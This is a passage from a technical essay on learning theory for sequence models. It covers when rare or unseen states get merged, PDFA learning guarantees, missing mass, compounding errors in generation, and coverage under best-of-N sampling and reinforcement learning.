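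The theorems also assume that the task is to predict futures of every length. If only the next L tokens counted, states that differ only later could merge. Next-token training scores a prediction at every position, so a difference that appears late still affects the loss, even though each prediction covers only one token. Under the keeper who looks in either state, "w" and "s" have the same next-token distribution and differ only in the report after a look. When a recurrent network reads the switch, it must store it immediately in the fixed-size summary it carries from token to token. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, can go back to the earlier tokens when the report is due. Both networks can be optimal, and neither then merges the two prefixes in the sense used here, which concerns predictions for all continuations, but their internal states right after "s" can be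 quite different.

### A predictor that ignores the board

Even a predictor that merges every state can do well on tests of single moves. In the variant of Connect-4 described earlier, the board has seven columns, and a move is invalid only if its column is full. Vafa and colleagues consider a predictor that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every prefix. With 1,000 rows, its next move is valid in more than 99% of all states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ boards. About 99.3% of them (1,000⁷) have no full column, so every move is valid.

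If every column on two boards has fewer than 100 disks, the same moves are valid on both for at least the next 900 turns, so testing only the next move reveals little about how the boards differ. Vafa and colleagues therefore propose compression and distinction scores, which compare longer continuations.

The 99% measures validity, and a predictor can score well on validity without having a low log loss. The loss depends on how people play, which the example leaves open. Suppose every record stopped after 1,000 moves and the players chose columns at random. The predictor would then assign exactly the right probabilities to every move. The board would hold at most 999 disks before any move, so no column could be full and no continuation that distinguishes two boards would occur. All boards reached after the same number of moves could therefore merge without increasing the loss.

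Now suppose the players fill the whole board, choosing at random among the columns that still have room. Every valid move then has positive probability, so no two boards can merge without increasing the predictor's loss. On average, the first column fills up with roughly 300 of the 7,000 moves left to play, so about 4% of the positions in a game have a full column, compared with 0.7% of all possible boards. From then on, the predictor assigns probability to full columns. It loses 0.22 bits per move when six columns are open, and 2.8 bits per move when only one is open and the move is certain. Over a whole game, the excess loss is roughly 230 bits, or about 0.03 bits per move.

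## When rare states are too cheap to keep apart

Merging two states leaves the loss unchanged only if the source gives them the same predictions on the support. If the predictions differ but one of the states is rare, merging raises the loss, possibly by so little that a learner gains almost nothing by keeping them apart.

### The cost of merging two states

Suppose the source is in one state at a fraction a of all token positions and in another at a fraction b, where b is no larger than a. The correct next-token distributions are P and Q. A predictor that merges the states has to use a single distribution R for both, so its excess loss per token is

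a · D(P‖R) + b · D(Q‖R).

The best choice is the weighted average M = (aP + bQ)/(a + b), because any other R adds (a + b) · D(M‖R) to the excess loss. With this choice, the cost of merging is

(a + b) · JS(P, Q),

where JS is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M) with weights proportional to a and b. It measures how much the next token reveals, on average, about which of the two states the source is in. Noam Slonim and Naftali Tishby used the same cost in 1999 in the agglomerative information bottleneck, a clustering method that repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger loses the least information.

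The next token cannot reveal more than there is to know about the state, so JS is at most the entropy of the weights. The cost is therefore at most a ln((a+b)/a) + b ln((a+b)/b), in nats. Since ln(1 + x) never exceeds x, the first term is at most b, which gives

cost ≤ b · [1 + ln((a+b)/b)].

This holds even if the states flatly contradict each other. The bound goes to zero as b does, but slightly more slowly.

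For example, suppose that 10% of the tokens in a long lamp log are reports on an unlit lamp and one in a million is a report on a lit one. The two reports are always different, so JS equals the entropy of the weights. Merging the two states in which a report is due raises the loss by about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token. After every look, the merged predictor gives the report 1 a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so whenever the lamp is on, it gives the wrong report a probability of nearly 1.

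That figure covers only the reports. Each report shows whether the lamp is on, so the predictor can recover the state afterwards. If the predictor also merged "off" and "on" at other times, the loss would increase further wherever the keeper's choices depend on the lamp.

Merging raises the average loss less if the predictions differ only slightly. The predictor could use P in both states, so the increase never exceeds b · D(Q‖P). Suppose a keeper chooses between waiting and switching, and waits half the time in a common state but 60% of the time in a state with a frequency of one in a million. The divergence is about 0.02 nats, so merging adds at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, roughly 600 times less than merging the contradictory reports.

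### When a distinction pays for itself

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the predictor with the smallest sum of description length and log loss on the data, both measured in bits. A distinction that takes 100 bits to describe is worth including once it saves more than 100 bits of loss, or 69.3 nats. At a saving of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, this takes about 5.5 million tokens.

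The table repeats the calculation for other frequencies of lit looks, with unlit looks still at 10%.

| Frequency of lit looks | Cost of merging (nats per token) | Tokens needed to save 100 bits | Lit looks in that many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 12,000 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 million | 5.5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 |

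Fewer lit looks are needed because the merged predictor assigns a lower probability to each one. A few examples can therefore justify separating contradictory states, but a small training set may not contain even that many. For the slight difference in waiting, justifying the separation requires at least 3.4 billion training tokens, which include about 3,400 visits to the rare state.

The 100 bits are an assumption, and the real figure depends on what else the predictor does. If it already tracks the lamp to predict the keeper's choices, it needs only a short extra rule for the reports. If one general rule covers both rare and common states, merging the rare ones may make the description longer by adding an exception. The argument from description length is therefore strongest for rare states that follow their own rules.

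Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for the length of its description, but a similar trade-off can arise from inductive bias. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) analyses a learner that draws parameter settings at random until one fits all the training data. Researchers use this learner to model gradient descent's bias towards functions that many parameter settings produce. If keeping two states apart fixes 100 extra bits of the parameters, random draws produce the predictor that merges them 2¹⁰⁰ times as often as the one that keeps them apart. A Bayesian learner that starts from this distribution, and scores settings by the probability they give to the data, comes to favour keeping the states apart once the distinction has reduced total log loss by more than 100 bits. A learner that requires an exact fit rules out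 the merged predictor after a single contradictory example.

### Learning the frequent parts of an automaton

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a finite automaton with a probability for each transition and for ending the text. In *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Clark and Thollard (2004) prove that an algorithm can learn PDFAs from examples with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With high probability, the learned automaton's excess log loss per text is below any chosen ε.

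The algorithm builds a graph, starting with one node for the beginning of a text. In each round it draws new texts and follows each one through the graph until it reaches a token for which the current node has no arrow. It puts the rest of the text on a pile for that node and token. Once a pile is large enough, the algorithm compares it with the piles of the existing nodes. If no complete remainder differs in frequency between the new pile and an existing node's pile by more than a set tolerance, the new arrow leads to that node. Otherwise the algorithm creates a new node. When no pile is large enough, the algorithm stops and sends all missing arrows to a single "ground node", which represents the low-frequency states.

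The theorem guarantees a separate node only for states whose expected number of visits per text exceeds a threshold. The ground node can merge all the others, however much they contradict one another, because together they add little to the excess loss. The proof bounds their contribution by the product of the number of states, the threshold, and a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic factor comes from the minimum probability that the algorithm gives every token.

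The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and 1/ε, but the quantities in the proof are far too large to be practical. Suppose a version of the lamp log ends at random, has four states, and is expected to continue for at most 100 more tokens from any of them. To get an excess loss below one nat per log with 90% confidence, the formula requires about 10³⁰ logs per round.

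In *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, Balle, Castro and Gavaldà build the same tolerance into a general model of such algorithms. In this model, a learner names two sets of prefixes and asks how much the distributions of their continuations differ. It may get no answer if either set has low probability. They justify this by arguing that the learner may not need a good approximation for such a set, and that getting one would take many examples.

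More recent algorithms for data streams follow a similar policy. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, create a state only after its count passes a threshold, and undo earlier merges when later data contradict them. To compare two states, they use a test that Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994. It rejects a merger if the frequencies of some continuation differ by more than

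√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and α controls the rate of false rejections. With α = 0.05 and a great many unlit looks, two lit looks are enough to keep the report states apart. The keeper who waits 60% instead of 50% of the time requires about 185 visits to the rare state. Statistical evidence for a distinction can thus arrive well before the distinction has saved 100 bits, but the algorithm doesn't run the test at all for a state whose count is too low.

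A state that few texts reach can still account for many tokens. Clark and Thollard describe a state that only one text in n reaches, but that then lasts for about n² tokens. If n is 1,000, the state is missing from 99.9% of texts, yet it accounts for an average of 1,000 tokens per text. A small error on each of those tokens can add up to a large total error, although a sample of a few hundred texts probably contains no example of the state. The merging formula handles this case correctly because a and b count token positions rather than texts, but a learner can't correct an error in a state it has never seen.

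Clark and Thollard also construct a harder case in which the average text stays short. Almost every text is the single letter a, and the rest are b followed by repetitions of a hidden string. A sample probably contains only a's, and whatever a learner outputs from it, its excess loss is at least 0.05 nats for some hidden string. Their theorem therefore requires a bound on the expected length of the text from every state, not only from the start.

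Variation distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of whole texts, removes this problem because a set of texts with a low total probability can contribute little to it, however long the texts are. Palmer and Goldberg say in *PAC Classification based on PAC Estimates of Label Class Distributions* that a learner can then learn from a number of samples that doesn't depend on text length, and that this is impossible with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

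### Guarantees after every history

A learner that must do well after every history cannot ignore the rare states. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, study an agent that earns rewards in an environment with automaton-like memory. The agent must find a policy whose expected future reward is close to the maximum after every history. It explores by choosing actions at random, learns a PDFA from the record using the AdaCT algorithm (Balle et al., 2013), and uses the PDFA to plan.

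AdaCT needs more samples to recover every state and transition as the rarest state or transition becomes less probable. Ronca and De Giacomo therefore include a parameter called reachability, the smallest nonzero probability of reaching any state within n random steps, where n is the number of states. Their learning time is polynomial in the inverse of reachability, among other quantities.

They also prove that every algorithm needs it. In their example, the agent moves through a chain of n positions, and at each step the episode has a 50% chance of hitting a dead end. The choice between two actions matters only at the last position, where two versions of the environment reward opposite choices. With 30 positions, the chance that any of a million episodes reaches the end is less than 0.2%. Until one does, the agent has no evidence about which version it is in.

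A mistake at the last position would barely change an average over episodes, but it counts in full when predictions must be right after every history. That requirement is the reason for assuming that every state has some minimum probability. Clark and Thollard do not need this assumption because they require only a low excess loss.

### Common states that are hard to tell apart

A distinction can be hard to learn even when the states it separates are common. Balle and colleagues consider texts of n random bits followed by one more bit, which indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the first n positions is odd. An automaton with at most 2n + 2 states can generate these texts by tracking whether the number of ones so far in the subset is odd or even. Once the first bit of the subset has appeared, odd and even are equally common.

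A predictor that merges the two parities loses one bit per text, because it has to guess the last bit. Specifying the subset takes n bits, so keeping the parities apart saves bits overall after about n texts. Balle and colleagues nevertheless prove that exponentially many comparisons are needed by a broad class of learners that can only compare, with limited precision, how sets of prefixes continue. If the last bit is always correct, the same problem can be solved in polynomial time with algebra. If it is sometimes wrong, the problem becomes noisy parity, which cryptographers assume to be hard.

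This kind of difficulty is relevant to neural networks because gradient descent with large batches or low-precision gradients has the same power as learning from statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the data. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) recalls this earlier result and constructs a large family of automata that such averages barely distinguish. No state is rare, because the inputs and starting states are uniformly random, but a learner still needs more than polynomially many queries or more than polynomially fine precision.

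These are worst cases, and typical automata can be easier to learn. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) studies automata with n states whose transitions are all chosen at random. The learner sees random binary words, each labeled by whether the automaton accepts it. For all but a vanishing fraction of transition tables, Cheng's algorithm learns in polynomial time to predict the labels of new words with an error below any chosen ε. The exponents can be enormous, however, and in one version the size of the first batch of data grows roughly as n to the power 573,722.

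Cheng measures the average error on random words of the same length as those in training, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular rare word.

### Why longer training strings can help

How rare a state is also depends on how long the texts are. Some states are so many transitions from an automaton's start state that short strings never reach them, though most long strings do. Henry and colleagues show how much this can matter for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

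Such a transformer corresponds to an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. The lamp automaton keeps returning to "off" and "on", so it is not in this class. For any two transformers in the class, Henry and colleagues derive a length C such that if both give the same output on every string of up to C tokens, they also do so on all longer strings. Matching outputs on training strings shorter than C do not guarantee this.

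With random training strings of up to K tokens, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to N · A(K), where N is the number of strings. A(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s for an alphabet of s symbols. A(K) is also a lower bound on the chance that a string of length K gets far enough to show whether the transformers differ.

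If C is 20 and there are two symbols, A(20) is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, but A(40) is about 0.56. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000. Once most strings get far enough, extra length adds little and extra strings matter more. Henry and colleagues tested networks on strings five times as long as those in training, and also found that, for a fixed number of tokens, longer training strings could be much better than more strings.

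Their main theorem assumes that the training strings are drawn uniformly, so every string up to the chosen length has positive weight. Under this assumption, longer texts can make rare evidence common, but they can't supply prefixes that the writers never produce.

### Several automata that fit the same sample

Ordinary text contains only valid sequences, so a learner that picks the smallest automaton that fits the text will get a single state that accepts everything. To avoid this, the learner needs either frequencies, as in the PDFA algorithms, or examples of invalid sequences.

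Even with both valid and invalid examples, the smallest automaton may not be unique. Suppose a sample of lamp logs labels the empty log, "s", "w", "l", "sl", "sw", "l0" and "sl1" as valid, and "0", "lw", "slw" and "sl0" as invalid. Any automaton that fits these twelve labels needs at least five states, including the reject state. The correct lamp automaton fits them with five, but so does an automaton in which the second switch leaves the lamp on, because the sample contains no look after two switches, which is the only thing that would distinguish them.

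Finding even one smallest automaton is hard in general. The learner must assign a state to every prefix in the sample, and prefixes with contradictory continuations need different states. Merging two prefixes also forces their extensions to merge, so an early merge that looks harmless can rule out the smallest automaton. As Baumgartner and Verwer note, E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Practical algorithms therefore merge states greedily.

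Some greedy algorithms return the correct automaton from any correctly labelled sample that includes a particular finite set of labelled strings, called a characteristic sample for the algorithm. For standard state-merging methods, this set contains strings that use every transition and continuations that show which state each transition leads to. For the lamp, it would have to include some evidence about a look after two switches. A characteristic sample can be small, but a text source may take a very long time to produce it, and will never do so if it includes a prefix of weight zero.

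The same problem affects exact learning of probabilistic automata. *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that no polynomial amount of data is enough to identify them exactly. PAC learning becomes possible if error is instead measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give any single string, because a string that is rare under both can differ only slightly in probability.

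Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm gets around the shortage of examples by letting the learner ask for them. In a membership query, the learner chooses a string and a teacher says whether it is valid. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a string on which it is wrong. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues report in *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Learning DFA* that the algorithm learns the automaton exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

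If the learner proposes the automaton in which the second switch does nothing, the teacher can reply with "ssl0", a valid string that the proposal rejects. The learner can also use membership queries to ask about a lit look directly, however rarely the keeper makes one. If no teacher can answer equivalence queries, the learner can test its proposal on random strings, but then the guarantee again depends on which strings are probable.

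### Whether networks learn in order of frequency

Merging two states adds more loss when the distinction between them matters more often, which suggests that a model learns such distinctions first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that neural networks acquire separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, in order of how often each one helps with prediction. If these frequencies follow a power law, the average loss also falls smoothly as a power law, even if the network learns each skill abruptly.

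One test of the idea used a mixture of small parity problems. Some input bits identified the problem, and the network had to report the parity of a few of the others. When the frequencies of the problems followed a power law, networks generally learned the common ones first, and performance on each improved suddenly. The evidence from language models was more tentative, because nobody knew in advance what their separate skills were.

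The hypothesis is most plausible for skills that are equally difficult and don't depend on one another, as in that experiment. Frequency alone cannot determine the order of learning, because the hardness results for parity and semiautomata show that a distinction can matter in every text and still give a gradient-based learner almost no usable signal. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that when skills built on one another, networks sometimes needed training on a broad mixture of tasks to learn a narrow one, because learning the simpler tasks helped them learn the harder ones faster. A network may therefore learn a rare distinction early if it can reuse what it has learned from common cases, or learn a common one late if it must first learn other skills.

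## How models come to face prefixes that their training text lacked

A prefix can be missing from the training text, or too rare in it, for three reasons. The source may be unable to produce it, as with "sl" when the keeper never looks at a lit lamp. The source may be able to produce it, but the training set happens to lack it. The training set may also contain it so rarely that a wrong prediction there barely changes the loss. More text can supply prefixes that the sample missed by chance, but a rare prefix keeps the same small share of the average loss.

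### How much of the source a training set misses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ possible prefixes of n tokens. That is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ prefixes of three tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten. A training set of 20 trillion tokens contains less than a fifth of the possible three-token prefixes.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, so the count exaggerates the problem. A better measure is the missing mass, the probability that the next text from the source begins with a prefix of the chosen length that the training set lacks. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it without knowing the source. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples that occur exactly once.

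The share of texts whose prefix is unique estimates the missing mass because the two have nearly the same expected value. The probability that N texts all lack the prefix x is (1 − p(x))ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ᴺ. The expected share of texts with a unique prefix is Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ᴺ⁻¹, which is larger by at most 1/N. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error in a single sample of N texts. With a million texts and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the true missing mass.

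The original lamp keeper can write 17 different prefixes of three tokens. A training set of twenty logs misses 25% of their weight on average, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing weight averages 27%. No complete log of a hundred tokens has a weight above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a trillion such logs almost certainly contain no repeats, which makes the estimate 100%.

Nearly every long prefix a model receives is therefore new, even if it comes from the training source. This does no harm when a rule connects new prefixes to old ones, as in the lamp example. Isolated facts are harder because a model can't work out, for example, a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to such facts, using the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate the share missing from it.

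The estimate covers only prefixes that the source can produce. If the keeper never looks at a lit lamp, the missing mass of three-token prefixes tends to zero as the logs accumulate, even though "sl" never appears in them.

### Whether anyone might type anything

Some token prefixes have weight zero in the training distribution, even though people might type anything. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given text in only one way. If "lamp" is a single token, the tokenizer never splits that word into four single-letter tokens, but a model that writes one token at a time can still produce them. Developers also filter their text, and a filter that removes every text of some kind leaves the prefixes found only in those texts with weight zero.

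The reply is hard to refute for prefixes that people can type. If one text in a million consists of tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, every prefix of n tokens has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ × 50,000⁻ⁿ. The source's conditional probabilities are then defined after every prefix, and only one predictor matches them all.

But those probabilities depend on who writes such text. The source's prediction is an average over kinds of writer:

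p(a|x) = Σₖ P(k|x) · pₖ(a|x),

where P(k|x) is the probability that a writer of kind k produced the prefix x, and pₖ is that writer's own distribution. After a strange prefix, the average is dominated by whichever writers were least unlikely to produce it.

Suppose a faulty program writes one lamp log in a million, picking each token uniformly from s, w, l, 0 and 1. The keeper who never looks at a lit lamp writes the rest. Only the program ever writes "sl", so that prefix has weight 10⁻⁶ × 1/25, or 4 × 10⁻⁸. The source now has full support, but a perfect predictor gives the true report after "sl" a probability of only 1/5. If a prankster who always lies about lit lamps wrote the odd logs instead, a perfect predictor would give the false report after "sl" a probability of 1. Neither the program nor the prankster changes the optimal prediction after "wl" much, because the keeper writes that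 prefix an eighth of the time and always reports truthfully.

A few careful writers in the training text would make the true report more probable. Suppose that one more log in every million comes from the original keeper, who looks in either state. This keeper then writes 61% of the logs that begin with "sl" and the program writes the other 39%, so the true report gets a probability of 69%.

Ordinary text has the same problem. No truthful news report has ever begun by announcing that the Moon has split in two. A report that begins this way was most likely written by a novelist or a prankster, so the best prediction of the next paragraph is what such a writer would say, which may differ from what would actually happen to the tides. The two sometimes agree, since textbook authors, engineers and careful novelists work out the consequences of events that never happened. But they can differ even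 if the training distribution gives every prefix a nonzero probability. Even where the source's conditional distribution is correct, a predictor can be wrong after that prefix and still be nearly optimal overall, because the prefix is so rare.

### When the text is not enough to predict its own continuation

A text may leave out more than who wrote the prefix. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) separates three distributions that accounts of language models often treat as one. The full process predicts the next token from both the text so far and the circumstances behind it, such as facts and intentions. The text-only law averages over those circumstances, given the text. The third is the distribution that a trained model has learned. A prefix is sufficient if the circumstances add no information about the next token. If the prefix is not sufficient, even a model that has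 learned the text-only law perfectly can predict poorly in the actual case.

Corielli's example is a string of zeros and ones from one of two hidden regimes. In one regime the digits alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin flip. Corielli lets the regime change from step to step, but the arithmetic is simpler if the regime stays fixed and both regimes are equally probable at the start. Five alternations in a row then make the alternating regime 32 times as probable as the coin. A perfect predictor that sees only the text gives a sixth alternation a probability of 98.5%, but the correct probability is 50% if the digits came from the coin.

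Corielli calls this false authority, which is a little harsh. The coin produced only one in 33 of the strings that look like this, so the predictor is right on average, and only someone who knows the regime can see its error.

Outside evidence can reduce the gap. Corielli adds a signal, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output, that identifies the regime correctly with probability γ. A signal in favour of the coin outweighs the text only if γ exceeds the probability that the text alone gave to the alternating regime, here 97%. The model must also have learned what the signal means. If a tool's output format never appeared in training, the model again faces a prefix of weight zero.

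### Users' prompts and the model's own output

Users don't draw their prompts from p. They describe machines found only in their own workshop, paste in corrupted files and combine instructions that no writer of the training text would put together. Other software adds search results and error messages to the prompt. Researchers also create unusual prefixes on purpose, for example by forcing detours on a model that gives directions.

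A model's own output can also take it off the training distribution, even when the user's input is ordinary. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes generation from teacher forcing, the usual way of training. Under teacher forcing, every prefix is text from the training data, whereas in generation each token the model picks becomes part of its next prefix. If the model picks a token that could never follow the current prefix in the training distribution, the resulting prefix is outside the distribution's support, and so is every longer prefix that begins with it.

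Cundy and Ermon illustrate the effect with a chain. In its simplest form, only one token can follow each prefix in the source, and the model gives the wrong tokens a total probability of e at every step. (Here e is the error per token, not the excess loss.) The loss on each right token is then −ln(1 − e) nats, so the divergence over n tokens is −n ln(1 − e), or about ne. The chance that n tokens of the model's own text depart from the data at some point is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

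| Tokens | Divergence in nats, e = 1% | Chance of leaving, e = 1% | Divergence in nats, e = 0.01% | Chance of leaving, e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.6% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 87% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 101 | Nearly 100% | 1.0 | 63% |

Cundy and Ermon conclude that the divergence is a poor measure of how often generated text stays within the data. This is fair when the divergence is large, but a small divergence does limit how often text leaves the data. In the chain, the chance of staying within the data is exactly exp(−D), where D is the divergence per text in nats. By Jensen's inequality, the chance is at least exp(−D) for any other source. If the excess loss is 0.01 nats per text, then at most 1% of texts leave the data. But researchers usually quote loss per token, and 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats over a thousand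 tokens, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

A network might copy the keeper who never looks at a lit lamp, except that it gives l a probability of 0.001 whenever the lamp is on. It makes about 37 choices per log with the lamp on, so about 3.6% of its logs include a look that the keeper would never have made. If the network then reports 0, the rest of the log comes after a false statement.

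The sampling temperature also affects the error rate. Sampling at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. In Corielli's example, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of breaking a truly alternating sequence from 1.5% to 11%.

### Whether a first error is fatal

The chain formula counts an output as wrong if any token is wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it assumes a single right answer, and that a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct the errors of a model whose individual predictions are good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead counts a text as acceptable until its accumulated error exceeds a budget. Reliability declines with length, and earlier errors make the decline steeper. If only an exact match counts, the budget is zero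 and the first wrong token makes the text unacceptable, as in the chain formula.

The formula also assumes a small error at every step, and training doesn't always achieve that. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which several paths lead out from a central node, and a model must write the path to a given goal. During training, the prefix includes the true path so far, so the model can get most nodes right by following the only edge onward. The first step requires looking ahead to the goal, and neither of the two architectures they tested learned to do this. With five paths, a guess at that step is right 20% of the time. After a wrong guess, the model has to continue from a prefix that never appeared in training, because every training path leads to its goal.

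Language models are also more likely to make errors when their history already contains their own errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. It tested models on a task that combined looking up numbers in a dictionary with keeping a running sum. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this is possible only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on scale in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when they reasoned in writing before answering. This suggests that self-conditioning is not inevitable. The paper also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

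### How error grows with length in theory

The chain fixes the error per token in advance. Theorists study how much error remains after training, which longer texts can reduce. If a model uses the same parameters at every position, a text of n tokens provides n training examples. With N texts, the error per token can then fall roughly as 1/(nN), so the error per text can fall roughly as 1/N, regardless of length.

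Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, recall a theorem by Foster and colleagues that makes this precise. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p(t) − √q(t))² over all texts t. If one of M candidate models matches the source exactly, the model with the lowest training loss has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a squared distance of at most

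2 ln(M/δ) / N.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a million texts and 95% confidence, the distance is at most 0.037. So any measure of quality between 0 and 1 is, on average, at most 0.037 lower for the model's texts than for the source's.

Real models are probably too small to match the source of all their training text, a problem theorists call misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if some candidate model has a squared distance of only ε² from the source, training on log loss can choose one whose squared distance is of order nε², capped at a constant. Every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has a worst case in which the error is at least of order n times the best achievable. Another method avoids this growth but requires an impractical amount of computation. For a simple class of linear models, a standard cryptographic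 assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and assume a limit on how far any candidate can underestimate a token's probability after any prefix. Under this assumption, the error from training on log loss is within a constant factor of the best candidate's at every sequence length, apart from the error due to limited data. The proof relies on the divergence decomposing exactly over prefixes, which the Hellinger distance does not. The error due to limited data does grow with length, in proportion to n/N, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable.

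Xu and colleagues describe the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found as an artifact of the metric, but the two results are compatible, and the choice of metric matters. Training on log loss finds nearly the best candidate by log loss, which may not be the candidate that writes the best text. A model that writes well but assigns almost no probability to one rare kind of text has a small Hellinger distance and a large divergence. Xu and colleagues also note that the best candidate's own divergence typically grows with length, so an error within a constant factor of it can still grow.

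Both papers compare distributions over whole texts that begin the way the training texts do. Their bounds limit how often a model strays from the training text, but not what it predicts after it has strayed.

### Why coverage predicts later success better than loss does

A model that goes wrong in most of its attempts can still be useful if someone can check the results. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. This works if the model gives good responses enough probability. Chen and colleagues measure this by the coverage profile, the share of the source's responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. Lower values are better.

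Suppose the source answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the model gives each correct answer at least a hundredth of the probability the source gives it. Each attempt by the model then has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, so 3,000 attempts include a correct answer at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

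Loss can be a misleading guide to coverage. In a graph reasoning task, the model's divergence from the source kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was small, coverage was about as good as divergence at predicting whether at least one of N attempts would succeed, and it was better when N was large. Training longer to lower the loss could therefore produce a model that did worse with many attempts.

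A coin that lands heads once in 10,000 flips shows how much the two measures can differ. A sample of 1,000 flips has about a 90% chance of containing no heads. The model that best fits a sample without heads gives heads a probability of zero. Its divergence from the source is then infinite, solely because the source can produce heads. But its coverage fails only when the coin lands heads, which is 0.01% of the time.

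Chen and colleagues found that next-token training favours good coverage even when the divergence is large, a result called the coverage principle. Suppose a model gives 1% of responses less than a thousandth of their true probability. A training set of 10,000 responses contains about 100 of these, and together they add at least 690 nats to the model's loss compared with the true distribution. The model is very unlikely to offset that much by chance on the other responses, so training to the lowest loss rules it out. The length of the responses need not matter because the argument counts whole responses.

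This result assumes that some candidate matches the source and, like other averages over p, it implies nothing about a prompt of weight zero.

### How reinforcement learning changes the prefixes that training covers

Ordinary training weights each prefix by p(x). In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a collection of prompts, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens that led to high scores more probable. In the standard policy-gradient method, the average update is

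Σₓ q(x) Σₐ q(a|x) · A(x, a) · ∇ ln q(a|x).

Here A(x, a) is how much choosing a after x raises or lowers the expected score, and ∇ ln q(a|x) is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of a. The sum again runs over prefixes, but each is now weighted by q(x), the probability that the model itself produces it in response to those prompts. A prefix that the source never produces can therefore enter training as soon as the model writes it. Whether a continuation counts as good also now depends on the grader instead of the habits of whoever writes such text.

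Suppose a grader knows the lamp's true state and gives a log one point if it contains no false report. The network looks at a lit lamp with probability 0.001 and then reports 0 nine times out of ten. Training can raise the score by making the true report more probable or by making the look less probable. Looking lowers the expected score by about 0.9. In the update to the network's logits, the push against looking is about ten times as strong as the push towards the true report, because the network rarely gives that report and so rarely gets the point for it. The network may mostly learn to avoid looking. As it does so, "sl" becomes rarer in its logs, and training corrects the report more slowly.

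Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response that the model never generates. Chen and colleagues note that researchers think reinforcement learning needs some form of coverage for this reason, although the theory is less settled than for best-of-N sampling.

Cundy and Ermon train on the model's own text without a grader. Their method, SequenceMatch, compares the training data with an equal mixture of that data and the model's text, which penalizes the model for generating sequences outside the data. It also adds a backspace token that deletes the previous token, since there may be no natural way to continue after a bad one. Models trained this way did better than ordinary ones at generating text and at arithmetic. However, training on a model's own prefixes does not remove every difficulty with length. The lower bound that Rohatgi and colleagues prove also covers online imitation learning,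 in which an expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached.

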